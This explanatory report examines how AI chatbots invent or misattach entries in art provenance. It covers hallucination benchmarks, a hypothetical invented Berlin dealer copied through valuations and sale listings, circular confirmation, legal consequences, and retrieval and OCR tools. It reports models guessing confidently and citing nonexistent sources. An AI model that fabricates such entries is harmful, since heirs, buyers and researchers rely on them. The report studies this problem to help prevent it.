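One of LLMpedia's million articles, *Nazi-Era Provenance Research*, is about this field. It correctly lists the Einsatzstab Reichsleiter Rosenberg among the organisations that looted art, but later credits the same organisation's "archival scholars" with research that led to the return of objects. A careful reader can catch that error from the article alone. The article also mentions a dealer named Siegfried Basser, and a reader can't tell from the text whether Basser existed. A researcher who found no trace of Basser would have grounds for suspicion, but the claim would still count as unsettled in an audit like this one.

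### Factuality scores that count abstentions

General tests of factual knowledge are less relevant to object histories, but some separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and the humanities. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention counts as zero. The index runs from −100 to 100.

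The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (2025) explains that this is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, though many readers will take it for the share of wrong answers on the whole test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025. It answered 53% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 47%, or about 41% of the whole test.

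A newer model can guess more often than the one it replaces. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 5 did better on the test overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or were already public, so newer scores can't be compared with those above. The company's general ranking of models now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. This weighting departs slightly from the right-or-wrong marking that Kalai and colleagues blame for models' guessing.

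On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. If the scoring rule is unchanged, subtraction gives the rest:

- Fable 5.1 answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly.
- It left about 10% without a right or wrong answer.
- Its hallucination rate was therefore about 22/32, or 69%.
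- Gemini 4 Carbon was no more accurate than Fable 5.1, so it answered at most about 68 − 54 = 14% wrongly.

On these figures, the model that knew the most did not make the fewest false statements. Artificial Analysis' later *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on this test, but accuracy is little guide to how either model behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

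These percentages don't apply to lots and dealers. The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources, and the details of a minor lot in a 1931 catalogue are probably much more obscure than most of the facts those questions cover. Models may get fewer questions about such lots right, and nobody knows whether they would abstain more often instead of answering wrongly.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* (2026) describes HalluHard, another general test, which checks both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. This comes closer to separating invented entries from misattached records. On research questions without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first check 38.6% of the time and the second 83.9%. With web search, the rates fell to 7% and 29.5%. Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and the questions were not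 about art. Still, a test of object histories that counted only nonexistent sales could miss most of the errors.

### Repeated questions and photographs

A model that answers a question correctly once may not do so again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to about 86%. So a dealer who tries a chatbot on one familiar collector's mark and gets the right name has learned little about whether it will identify the next mark correctly.

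Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. If someone photographs the back of a drawing and asks what the stamp says, a model that misreads one letter may go on to describe a real collector who never owned the sheet.

The 73% is a share of errors, not the chance that a model misreads a picture. The exam also consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But a faint, partial stamp on old paper is presumably harder to read than a neon sign.

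### A test that would count invented entries

A proper test would involve asking models about the sales and owners of individual objects, then recording where they declined to answer and marking each entry they gave as correct, invented, or real but attached to the wrong object. The questions would need to cover real lots, made-up lots, and objects with no known record for some period.

The real lots could come from German Sales, the collection of more than 15,500 digitised catalogues that Zinnen and colleagues used. Testers would give the model an object's description and size, withhold the auction house, date and lot number, and ask where it sold. They should include both famous sales and rarely cited catalogues. Specialists would write believable descriptions for the made-up lots and check that they match no known work. The last group would be real objects with a documented gap, such as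 the Dix watercolour whose published history starts in 1965.

The table shows how testers might score some made-up answers.

| Object | Correct | Abstained | Invented | Misattached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lot: Dix's *Mutter und Kind* | Fischer, Lucerne, 30 June 1939 | "I don't know where it sold" | Fischer, Lucerne, 25 December 1939 | Lot 37 of the June sale, which was another Dix |
| Made-up lot: a Dix portrait that does not exist | Not possible | "I know of no such sale" | A Berlin auction that never took place | The sale of a real Dix portrait |
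| No known record: the Dix watercolour before 1965 | A record that checkers can match to the sheet | "The owner is unknown" | "With Galerie Torvald Lenz, Berlin" | The sale of a different Dix watercolour |

Testers need to decide in advance how to classify some answers. A wrong lot number could count as misattached if it matches another real lot, and as invented if it matches none. "Private collection, Berlin" should count as invented when it fills a gap and no record supports it. Objects with no known record are the hardest to score, because a model might cite a genuine document that specialists had missed. Testers should therefore agree beforehand which catalogues, databases and archives to search, look up every entry there, and report separately any they cannot settle.

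They should also publish all four counts for each group of objects instead of one average, because an average can rise while the score for one group falls, as happened in *Pothen*. Jiang and colleagues withheld the photographs from two models and gave them only the museum's name and the object's title. The models declined to name a creator about 97% of the time, and their creator scores rose because many of the objects have no known or recorded maker. On objects with a named maker, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 15.6% to 1.2%.

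The number of entries matters as well. Suppose a model produces 100 entries and testers find no inventions. If the true rate is p and the entries are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A model that invents 3% of its entries would still pass a test of 100 entries, with no inventions found, about one time in twenty. When a test finds no inventions, the 95% upper limit on the invention rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of entries checked. Testers therefore need about 300 entries without an invention to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

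A 3% rate may sound harmless, but an object history usually has several entries. For a history with ten independent entries, the chance of at least one invention is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about one history in four.

Entries in the same history are probably not independent, since a model that has invented a dealer may go on to invent the dealer's customer. In the extreme case, the ten entries in a history are either all sound or all invented. A hundred clean entries would then count as only ten independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. A 3% rate would mean that 3% of histories were entirely invented. Testers can avoid most of this problem by scoring one randomly chosen entry from each of several hundred histories, then scoring a smaller number of histories in full to measure how much the inventions cluster.

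## How do inventions reach dossiers and sale listings?

An invented entry in a chat window can mislead only the person who asked for it, until that person copies it into something others rely on, such as a valuation, a dossier or a consignment form. The best evidence that AI-written documents reach other people this way comes from the insurance trade.

### What insurers and valuers have seen

In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that owners were using AI-generated documents to support valuations and insurance claims for art. Some of what it described was forgery. Olivia Eccleston, an art insurance broker at Marsh, said that chatbots help fraudsters produce convincing invoices, valuations and certificates of authenticity. ArtDependence's *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* (2025) reports a remark by Harry Smith, head of the valuation firm Gurr Johns, that a forger no longer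 has to invent a professor to vouch for a picture, because the software can do it.

Other owners acted in good faith. According to Wilkins, they used AI to look for their works in reference databases, and it gave them hallucinated results. ArtDependence adds that they believed the false references. These accounts give no figures for either group. They also don't report what the honest owners did next, so it is unclear whether any of the false references ended up in a policy or a sale catalogue.

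The most detailed case is an insurance claim for a collection of decorative paintings. According to two news reports, ForkLog's *AI Utilised for Forging Art Documentation* and Fakti's *Fraudsters are using AI to generate art authenticity documents* (2025), the claimant sent dozens of appraisal certificates to a loss adjuster, a specialist who investigates claims for insurers. The certificates seemed convincing until the adjuster noticed that they all had the same text in the description field, although each was for a different picture. In Wilkins' version, the adjuster relied on metadata, the hidden information in a digital file about how and when it was made, and concluded that the whole collection was fake. Wilkins may have merged two stories, because Fakti attributes the metadata checks to Grace Best-Devereux of the claims firm Sedgwick.

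The case is weak evidence about language models. The adjuster suspected an automated system, but an ordinary template that pastes one description into every certificate would produce the same repetition. A chatbot would probably have varied the wording, leaving the adjuster no repetition to notice. None of the three accounts establishes what produced the certificates or whether the claimant knew they were false.

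Metadata would be little help in catching an honest mistake, because an owner who retypes a chatbot's answer into a letter creates a genuine letter with genuine metadata.

### One invented entry, from chat to price database

In a hypothetical example, Anna inherits a drawing of a Berlin street, dated 1926, and a receipt showing that her grandfather bought it in Munich in 1968. She asks a chatbot who owned the drawing before the war, and it names a dealer who never existed.

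| Document | Wording of the entry | What drops out | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | "It may have been with Galerie Torvald Lenz, Berlin, by 1931, but I can't confirm this." | Nothing yet | Anna, if she asks for the record behind it |
| Anna's notes | "Galerie Torvald Lenz, Berlin, by 1931 (AI, check!)" | "May have been" | Anna, if she does check |
| Valuation | "Galerie Torvald Lenz, Berlin, 1931; the owner's grandfather, Munich, 1968; by descent" | "AI, check!", the word "by" and the gap | The valuer |
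| Insurance file | "Provenance as per valuation" | Anna's notes | The underwriter or, after a loss, the adjuster |
| Consignment form | "Galerie Torvald Lenz, Berlin; my grandfather, 1968" | The year 1931, and the valuer's caveats about what the valuation covers | The auction house's specialist |
| Sale listing | "Galerie Torvald Lenz, Berlin; private collection, Munich; thence by descent" | The year 1968, and the fact that Anna supplied the history | The specialist, bidders, researchers, heirs |
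| Price database | The listing's text, with the price | Any correction the auction house makes later | Almost nobody |

Each person in this chain shortens the entry to fit their own document, and much of what they cut is doubt, though nobody lies. The worst step is probably from Anna's notes to the valuation, because a formal report has no obvious place for "AI, check!" The valuer also uses semicolons, which mark direct transfers under the American convention. The entry therefore reads as a direct sale from Lenz to the grandfather, when 37 years between them, including the whole Nazi period, are unknown.

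The valuer could catch the mistake, but Anna is paying for a valuation, and an obscure dealer's name may not change it much. The underwriter has even less reason to check. If the drawing is later stolen, an adjuster may read the file closely, but by then the drawing can't be compared with the records.

The last person who might question the name is the specialist at the auction house, who may know the Berlin trade well enough to find it odd. But by now the name also appears in a professional valuation and an insurance file. A specialist with 200 lots to catalogue may take those as two confirmations, even though both come from Anna's notes.

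Real histories contain plenty of doubt that this kind of copying can remove. Tate's history of a William Beechey portrait goes from the first owner's daughter, who had it by 1838, to "…; ? Colville Hyde sale, Christies, London, 2 March 1922". Ellipses also precede the next two names, the New York dealers Scott & Fowles and the collector John M. Schiff. A hurried cataloguer could shorten this to "Colville Hyde sale, 1922; Scott & Fowles; John M. Schiff", dropping the question mark and all three signs of a gap. Tate also has a heading for open questions about the Nazi years, which sale listings rarely have. Tate's note under that heading for another work reads "No source or date of acquisition by Beckett".

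Kress Foundation's *Lady with a Fan*, the page for a Van Dyck portrait in Washington, has "probably" or "possibly" before the name of every owner before 1928, as well as numbered notes. Without the adverbs and notes, it would read as if ownership had passed with certainty from an archduke through the nobility of Genoa.

### Software that drafts lot descriptions

Auction houses can now buy software that writes listings. The makers' descriptions of how it treats an object's history are claims about their products rather than test results.

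AuctionWriter's *AI Auction Software* promises descriptions that "capture condition, provenance, and standout features". The user can add notes on a lot, and the software treats them as authoritative. This is sensible for details the cataloguer can see, such as a maker's name or a chip in the rim. But if the notes include an invented dealer, such as Galerie Torvald Lenz, the software treats that as authoritative too.

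Sablot's *Auction software, intake through to aftersales* goes further and promises that its product "will not invent provenance, citations or dimensions". The auction house types the provenance into a field, and the software writes a description from the fields and a photograph in about a minute. Even if that promise always holds, it covers only what the software adds, and Anna's dealer would already be in the provenance field. The sample lot on Sablot's page is a Byzantine gold cross with the provenance "Private British Collection, circa 1990s". A polished description based on that line would still not show where the cross was found.

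LiveArt's *From image to catalogue entry in seconds* describes a system that instead matches a user's photograph against a database and brings in "all known provenance and sale history". Because the records are real, the main risk is attaching them to the wrong object. According to the page, the system can handle prints, which come in editions. Two impressions of one etching can look the same in a photograph but have had different owners, so a correct match to the image could still bring in the wrong history. LiveArt expects specialists to "review and refine" the entry. They would need to compare edition numbers, marks and stains, but they have little prompting to do so when the entry already looks finished.

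Independent evidence of errors in published listings is scarce. Jalopnik's *Bring A Trailer Accidentally Lists An AI-Altered Cadillac For Sale* reports that the US car auction site admitted publishing a listing with an AI-altered car, although the site says its team vets listings every day. That error did not concern who had owned the car. No published case seems to trace an ownership entry from a chatbot's answer to an art listing. Press reports support the early part of Anna's route, in which an owner believes a hallucinated reference, but the rest is plausible and undocumented.

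### False names before chatbots

False names could survive for decades in object histories without AI. The National Gallery of Victoria (NGV) in Melbourne bought *Lady with a Fan*, a portrait by the Dutch painter Gerard ter Borch of about 1660, from the dealer Wildenstein in 1945. Its published history later included a "Dr. Grunden of Hamburg", or "Gründen" in some versions. *Battle for a Lady*, a 2007 magazine investigation by Marr, reports that the gallery mistyped the name "Emden" in the late 1930s, when Wildenstein first offered the picture. The name then changed form as books and catalogues repeated it, until the gallery put "Gründen" online in 2001.

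Open Art Data's *Claim against National Gallery Victoria* (2023) asks how a typing error turns Emden into Grunden. Repeated copying could explain it, since several small changes can add up to a new surname. Anyone searching under "Emden" would not have found the painting.

Juan Carlos Emden, whose grandfather Max had owned department stores in Germany, found it anyway. He recognised the previous owner's name, Bromberg, because the Brombergs were related to his family by marriage, and he guessed that "Gründen" should read "Emden". He wrote to the gallery in 2004. It searched its archive, agreed with him and corrected its website in March 2005.

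The correction fixed the spelling, but the name itself may have been wrong. The histories of two paintings in Washington and one in Allentown, Pennsylvania, also list Emden between the Brombergs and Wildenstein. These three histories may not be independent support for the name, because all four may depend on one unexplained statement. When the Washington museum asked about its two pictures, Wildenstein answered in 2005 that it could not tell from its records where Emden's name had come from.

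In 2025 the NGV concluded that Henry Bromberg, a Hamburg judge, had owned the ter Borch and lost it in a forced sale in the late 1930s. It returned the painting to his heirs without disclosing the new evidence, according to *Dutch masterpiece is returned to Jewish family after over 80 years* (Marlow, 2025). Jason Schulman, a researcher who has studied such works in Australian museums, told Marlow that the archival sources clearly pointed to the Brombergs.

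One earlier clue was a memo cited in the National Gallery of Victoria's own notes. The dealer Joseph Duveen wrote it on 25 November 1923, after a relative of the Brombergs offered him four paintings, including this one under the title *Portrait of a woman standing*. The memo doesn't prove who owned the picture in 1938, but a later reader can check the next name against it. The title also shows why a search by title can fail.

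The forger John Drewe deliberately exploited people's trust in documents. From the mid-1980s he sold paintings by an accomplice, John Myatt, as works by Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and others. The pictures were poor, and Myatt used modern household paint. Houghton (2003), who headed the Tate's library and archive, explains in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* that Drewe put his effort into the documents.

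To make a bill of sale, Drewe asked an archive for a photocopy of a real dealer's letterhead. He typed details of the forged painting on a typewriter of the right age, pasted them in, sometimes added the archive's stamp, and photocopied the result. Later he put false records into the collections. He slipped a photograph of a forged Giacometti into an album of works that the Hanover Gallery had handled, and replaced at least three exhibition catalogues in two London libraries with forged ones. He also gave £20,000 for cataloguing to the Tate Archive, where he was a reader.

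People trusted the papers over their own judgment of the paintings. A Nicholson expert doubted one painting but decided he must be mistaken when he saw the documents. When the Tate's archivist could not find the originals of papers that dealers had shown her, she first suspected that they had been misfiled or stolen. Staff who receive a chatbot's invented reference to their holdings also cannot be sure whether the item is missing or never existed.

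A duplicate catalogue helped to expose the fraud. Drewe had swapped a catalogue in the National Art Library for a forgery that listed three Giacomettis, one of them with a picture, without knowing that the library had a second copy. V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) describes the original, which lists one Giacometti and has no pictures. A court sent Drewe to prison in 1999. That year, The Art Newspaper's *The Modernist fakes mountain* (1999) reported that nearly 200 of the forged works might be on the market and that the newspaper had tracked down 40. By 2016, according to the V&A, investigators had recovered only about 70 of more than 200, so some owners presumably still have both the painting and its false papers.

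Drewe needed a registered reader's card, an old typewriter and years to place false records where researchers would find them. Anna's listing reaches the same kind of researcher because an auction house publishes it.

### When a listing becomes the source

Suppose the drawing sells, and its buyer asks a chatbot with web search about Galerie Torvald Lenz. The search might find the auction listing and two price databases that copied it. The chatbot then answers that the gallery owned the drawing and links to all three pages. Every link works, and every page contains the entry. Through this process, called circular confirmation, the first chatbot's guess has become a claim with three sources, and the buyer has no reason to suspect that they all go back to Anna's question.

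The number of sources matters less than whether they are independent, which a short calculation can show. Say a researcher gives the Lenz entry a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. An independent exhibition catalogue from 1931 might have a matching line 80% of the time if the entry is true and 2% of the time if it is false. Finding the line multiplies the odds by

0.80/0.02 = 40

The odds become 40 to 9, a chance of about 82%. A price database that copies every listing will contain the entry whether it is true or false. Finding it there therefore multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the chance at 10%, even if ten such databases contain it.

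Copying could also affect a chatbot that doesn't search. Models tend to get one-off facts wrong, but the Lenz entry is no longer one-off once several databases have it. A later model might learn it as well as a genuine sale of similar fame. Under Kalai and Vempala's odd definition of a fact, the entry would then count as true.

No one appears to have documented a case in which a model's invention was published online, then retrieved by a chatbot and cited in an object history. But models do invent entries, and they can search the web. The model-written LLMpedia already has a page about Nazi-era provenance, and a chatbot that retrieved it could cite it as a reference work. Academic publishing has a similar weakness, because a scholar can copy an invented reference from someone else's bibliography. Such a case would be only indirect evidence about the art trade, which has nothing like a universal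 index in which to look up a suspect sale.

An error is hard to correct once it has been copied. The NGV could change its website in a day, but it couldn't change the books and catalogues that had used the wrong name. If Anna's auction house removes Lenz from its page, the databases may keep the old text, and a search may show their version first.

### What an honest owner faces

Anna's position depends on where she lives and what she signed. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 requires private customers to take reasonable care not to misrepresent facts when they buy cover. An insurer has a remedy only if it can show that the misstatement affected its decision. If the mistake was careless, the insurer can reduce the payment in proportion to the premium it would have charged. If it would have refused a careless customer the policy, it can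 reject the claim but must return the premiums. If the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, it can reject every claim and usually keep the premiums. The name of a minor pre-war dealer might not have affected the decision, in which case Anna would lose nothing. It seems to be an open question whether trusting a chatbot counts as reasonable care.

Anna may face an unpleasant investigation even though the law distinguishes carelessness from fraud. The UK insurer Aviva identified more than 18,400 suspect claims in 2025, worth £233 million, and reports a growing number with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, according to LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025*. Most of the fraud Aviva finds is in motor insurance, and the report does not mention art, but an adjuster who has seen many such claims has good reason to be wary of Anna's. In the British trade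 press, Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, calls on insurers and technology companies to act as more customers use AI to handle their claims.

In the United States, two insurers are contesting a $19.7 million claim for paintings forged in the name of Jean-Michel Basquiat. The FBI seized the paintings in 2022, and a former Los Angeles auctioneer admitted creating fakes. Schneider (2025) reports in *Insurers Balk at $19.7M Claim on Fake Basquiat Paintings Seized by FBI* that the insurers consider the works worthless. The owners deny this and say that they acted in good faith and that authenticity should not decide the claim. The case shows that an owner's honesty may not settle what an insurer owes, though it concerns forged paintings rather than a false entry for a genuine one and has nothing to do with chatbots. If the Lenz entry had raised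 the insured value of Anna's drawing, an American insurer could accept that she was honest and still dispute the figure.

Selling an object creates other duties. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a factual description that forms part of the bargain can be a warranty even if the seller never meant to guarantee anything. An honest American seller could therefore owe a buyer money for naming a dealer who never existed. But the buyer can't count on recovering it. Dixon and Shufro, writing about forgeries in a New York University law journal, describe US protections as a patchwork of contract, tort and state law that leaves buyers bearing the risk.

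The auction house's own liability is a separate matter. In England, a buyer sued Christie's over its description of a pair of porphyry urns, a case the trade magazine Insurance Post covered in *Extra duty to 'special client'*. The first judge held that Christie's should have told this valued client about the uncertainty, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2005. The case concerned an expert opinion that Christie's had formed itself, so the ruling would be a poor defence for a house that had only copied a name from a consignment form.

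In any of these countries, Anna's best protection is probably the chat and her note saying "AI, check!", which everyone else cut from the record. If she kept them, she can show where the name came from and that she didn't make it up, though she would also have to explain why she never checked it.

### Heirs and countries of origin

An invented entry that fills a gap in a provenance can harm people who have never heard of the work's owner. In the late 1990s, museums began to publish lists of works whose whereabouts in the Nazi years were uncertain. The NGV listed 24 works in 2001, including *Lady with a Fan* because its provenance had a long gap after the Brombergs. That gap brought the painting to the attention of Juan Carlos Emden. Had someone filled it with an invented sale to a Dutch collector in 1928, the gallery might have left the painting off its list, and neither family might have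 found it.

An invention also gives claimants more to disprove. Marr reports that Gerard Vaughan, then the NGV's director, held that the painting belonged to the people of Victoria unless the Emdens could prove otherwise, and that the gallery wanted evidence that would stand up in court. Under a rule like that, heirs faced with an invented owner from 1928 must first show that he never had the picture. That is hard to prove from archives, because the heirs would be relying on the absence of a record.

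Records attached to the wrong object can mislead heirs. If a model wrongly places Anna's drawing in the collection of a real family that the Nazis robbed, that family may spend years pursuing her drawing while the one they lost remains unrecovered. Anna, meanwhile, may find that no auction house will accept hers.

For antiquities, the injured party is often a country. Antiques Trade Gazette's *News in brief* reports that Christie's withdrew three ancient Greek objects from a sale over their links to the dealer Gianfranco Becchina. A court in Rome had convicted him of illicit dealing, and he was appealing. The objects were a cup, the lid of a bowl and a water jar, each estimated at between $7,000 and $20,000. Christie's denied knowing of the links beforehand and said it publishes its catalogues well ahead of its sales. This gives outsiders time to object, but they need a true name or an object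 they can recognise.

Dates matter as much as names. Many museums and dealers are far more cautious about objects with no recorded history before 1970, the year of the UNESCO convention against illicit trade in cultural property. An invented "Swiss private collection, by 1965" would give a recently looted cup the earlier history they look for. Italy or Greece would then have to show that the collection never existed or that the cup was still in the ground in 1965, and the second is hard to prove because looters don't keep excavation records.

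## Does searching real records prevent inventions?

Retrieval means giving a model records found by a search, so that it answers from them instead of from memory. This probably prevents many invented entries, because a model with a real sale record has fewer details to guess. It does much less to prevent real records from being attached to the wrong object, since a search can return the sale of a different object.

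Nobody seems to have measured how much searching real records reduces inventions in object histories. The closest figure comes from the HalluHard test, in which Claude Opus 4.5 with web search still cited nonexistent sources 7% of the time. If 7% of the entries in object histories were invented, and the errors were independent, about half of histories with ten entries would contain at least one invention.

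### From a question to a scanned catalogue

Henrickson and colleagues describe every step of their search tool for German Sales, the part of the Getty Provenance Index that covers German-language auctions of the early 20th century. The tool would process the record of Dix's *Mutter und Kind* roughly as follows.

1. Software indexes the lot. It joins the printed description to the artist, auction house, sale date and object type, and stores the link to the scanned catalogue alongside.
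2. An OpenAI model converts this text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents what the text is about.
3. When a user types a question, the same model converts it into another list of numbers, and a search program finds the 100 records whose lists are most similar.
4. An optional filter limits the search, for example to one auction house or to drawings.
5. Another model, called a reranker, scores the leading records against the question again and puts the best ones first.
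6. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, summarises the records, explains why it kept or dropped them, and gives the link to the scanned catalogue.

The search program compares two lists by multiplying each number in one by the matching number in the other and adding the results. In a made-up example with two numbers per list, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 against a record at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60 against a record at (1, 0), so the first record ranks higher.

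This method can match texts that have no words in common. An English request for charcoal drawings by Max Liebermann returned German entries that described the medium in several ways, including one that mentioned charcoal only in the middle of a long sentence. The tool also matched "Gebrannter Ton" (fired clay) with terracotta. An heir who reads no German and doesn't know the cataloguers' abbreviations would struggle to find such entries with an ordinary keyword search.

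But the score measures how similar two texts are, and similar texts can describe different objects. Dix's portraits of Anita Berber and of his parents had the same artist, auction house and sale date, so their records would have much in common. The search also returns the 100 nearest records even if none of them fits the question, and GPT-4o then has to reject them all.

### What the test of this tool measured

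Henrickson and colleagues first tested the search with 20 questions on a random sample of 10,000 records, without the filter or the reranker. They rewrote each question as a query in SQL, a standard database language, and used the results as an answer key. Recall is the share of records in the answer key that appeared among the 100 retrieved.

On average, the search found 85.2% of the matching records for specific questions, such as whether Fischer sold any paintings by Dix in 1939. For vague questions, such as a request for gouaches of Venice without naming an artist, it found 64.3%. If 20 records matched, the search would miss about three for a specific question and about seven for a vague one.

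The answer key was rough for vague questions. The published example looks for family scenes by searching descriptions for the German words for family, child and woman. A lot described as "Mutter mit Säugling" (mother with infant) would fit the request, but the key would leave it out because the description contains none of those words.

The researchers also rated GPT-4o's answers from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). They repeated this at the end of the study with a new sample of questions, 100,000 records, and both the filter and the reranker on.

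| Type of question | First test: questions | First test: recall | First test: rating | Final test: questions | Final test: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 8 | 85.2% | 2.88 | 7 | 3.00 |
| Vague | 7 | 64.3% | 2.29 | 7 | 2.43 |
| Russian or Mandarin translations | 2 | 100% | 3.00 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Out of scope | 3 | 100% | 2.67 | 3 | 3.00 |

The final sample is reported as 20 questions, but the published rows add up to 19. The improvement is also small. For vague questions, the average ratings of 2.29 and 2.43 correspond to totals of 16 and 17 points out of 21, so a better answer to a single question would account for the whole difference.

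Between the two rounds of rating, the researchers ran 100 questions on the 100,000 records in four configurations: the search alone, with the filter, with the reranker, and with both. The reranker improved the results overall. The filter raised precision, the share of retrieved records that were relevant, but it could remove relevant records whose fields were blank or inconsistent. Results for specific questions were best with both. For vague questions, the filter alone found the widest range of relevant records, and adding the reranker gave the most relevant records at the top of the list.

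Recall can't be compared directly across the four configurations because the researchers counted the top 100 results without the reranker but only the top ten with it. If 40 records match a question, recall over the top ten can't exceed 25%, however good the reranker is.

None of these scores counts inventions. A summary that described the right Dix but added a buyer who never existed might still earn a 3 for relevance. Henrickson and colleagues write that retrieval reduces the risk of fabricated responses, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Testing it would have required asking GPT-4o the same questions with and without the records and checking every entry in both sets of answers.

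The out-of-scope questions come closest to a test for inventions, but each round of rating included only three. One asked about sharks suspended in tanks at the Tate and another about a balloon dog by Jeff Koons, and the tool correctly offered no records for either. Even if it handled all three questions in a round perfectly, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 63%, by the same calculation as for 100 clean entries. The questions were also easy, because no German auction catalogue from the 1930s could have listed a Koons. A question about a believable Dix drawing that never went to auction would be much harder, because the search would return many real Dix drawings.

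The errors the researchers reported look more like mismatched records than inventions. A request for a drawing attributed to a 15th-century Italian artist returned a painting. In the final round, a request for Venetian scenes that were not paintings returned works including an oil on cardboard. Both records were genuine but didn't fit the request.

### Turning the question into a database query

The AI Provenance Assistant appears to work differently. Three Santa Clara University professors built it to search records of about 30,000 works that passed through the Jeu de Paume, a Paris museum where the Nazis stored looted art. According to the university, the AI turns a question into a search and tries related terms, other spellings and translated names. Haibing Lu, who built the system, says it automatically translates the question into code. The database then presumably runs that code, and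 the AI explains the results in plain language.

This design suits questions about totals. When asked how many works went to Nazi leaders, the assistant answered that the database records 208, including 81 that went to Hitler. A tool that gives a language model only the 100 nearest records could not count them, because at least 108 of the 208 would never reach the model. A database query can also return nothing, which is a clearer warning than 100 poor matches.

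The model can still write the wrong query. In a made-up example, it might turn the question about Nazi leaders into this:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM works WHERE recipient IN ('Hitler', 'Göring')`

The count would omit every other Nazi leader, as well as any work whose record spells the second name "Goering", but it would look as exact as a correct count. Tools of this kind should show the query so that researchers have a chance of spotting the problem.

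A query can also attach real records to the wrong person. NHPR's *An AI chatbot is joining the search for art* (2026) describes how the question "What artworks belong to Hugo Simon?" produces a list of more than 70 works connected with Simon, a Jewish banker and collector. If the model searched for the surname alone, the list could include works that belonged to other people called Simon. Trying more spellings finds more of the right records but also increases the risk of this mistake.

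Legacy Explorer brings together records from several archives. The Jewish Digital Cultural Recovery Project Foundation (JDCRP) launched it in December 2025, according to the foundation's *Press Releases*. TIAMSA's *ANN* (2026), an announcement of the foundation's online demonstration, says the first release made more than 56,000 digitised records searchable in one place. They include previously unscanned photographs and material from the Allies' post-war art depots at Wiesbaden and Marburg. Users can search that material document by document for the first time.

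The JDCRP promoted generative AI for this work before the launch, in its online exhibition *Decoding the Records of Cultural Plunder* (2025). The foundation's *General Information* lists press coverage that includes an ARTnews headline from August 2026 about the addition of AI to the search tool. Legacy Explorer has pages for the "presumed owners" of objects. A chatbot that summarised such a page and left out "presumed" would present a researcher's hypothesis about ownership as fact. Neither Santa Clara nor the JDCRP seems to have published an error rate for its tool.

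### Mistakes that enter the index

Before anyone can search a printed catalogue lot by lot, a person or a program has to turn its pages into separate records. Any mistake at that stage enters the index, and a language model that copies the record accurately will repeat the mistake.

In their *Lot Machine* test, Zinnen and colleagues measured how accurately models copied the text of old German sale catalogues. The character error rate is the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the copy, divided by the length of the correct text. The table gives it for lots whose numbers matched the human version, and then with unmatched lots included.

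| Model | Matched lots only | Including unmatched lots |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-OCR | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma4-31B | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 16% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 21% | 29% |
| InternVL3-Q8 | 24% | 36% |

Mistral's result is probably too favourable, because the annotator made the answer key by correcting Mistral's own drafts, and the key may have kept some features of those drafts. However, the researchers left out larger models because of their cost and repeated timeouts, and the best models of late 2026 may read these pages better than any in the table.

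A wrong digit in a lot number does more harm than a wrong letter in "blonde", because it sends the reader to a different object. On the test's main similarity score, Mistral reached 0.99 for dimensions, 0.81 for the artist's name and 0.61 for the type of object. Much of the difference in names came from word order, such as "Lueger M." instead of "M. Lueger". A person would see that these are the same artist, but software that links records by name might not.

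Catalogues also use ditto marks to repeat an artist's name from the line above. Zinnen and colleagues told the models to replace each mark with the words it stood for. If a model picks the wrong line, the record attributes a real picture to a real artist who didn't make it. The artist field doesn't show that a program inferred the name, and the record format had no way to express uncertainty. The researchers strongly recommend that people check the output, especially from smaller models.

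Most models did worse on art catalogues than on catalogues of mixed household goods. The researchers had expected the opposite, because art entries follow more regular conventions. Mistral scored 0.85 on art catalogues and 0.91 on mixed ones, and Gemini-Flash scored 0.70 and 0.83. The researchers suggest that specialised vocabulary and references between lots made the art catalogues harder.

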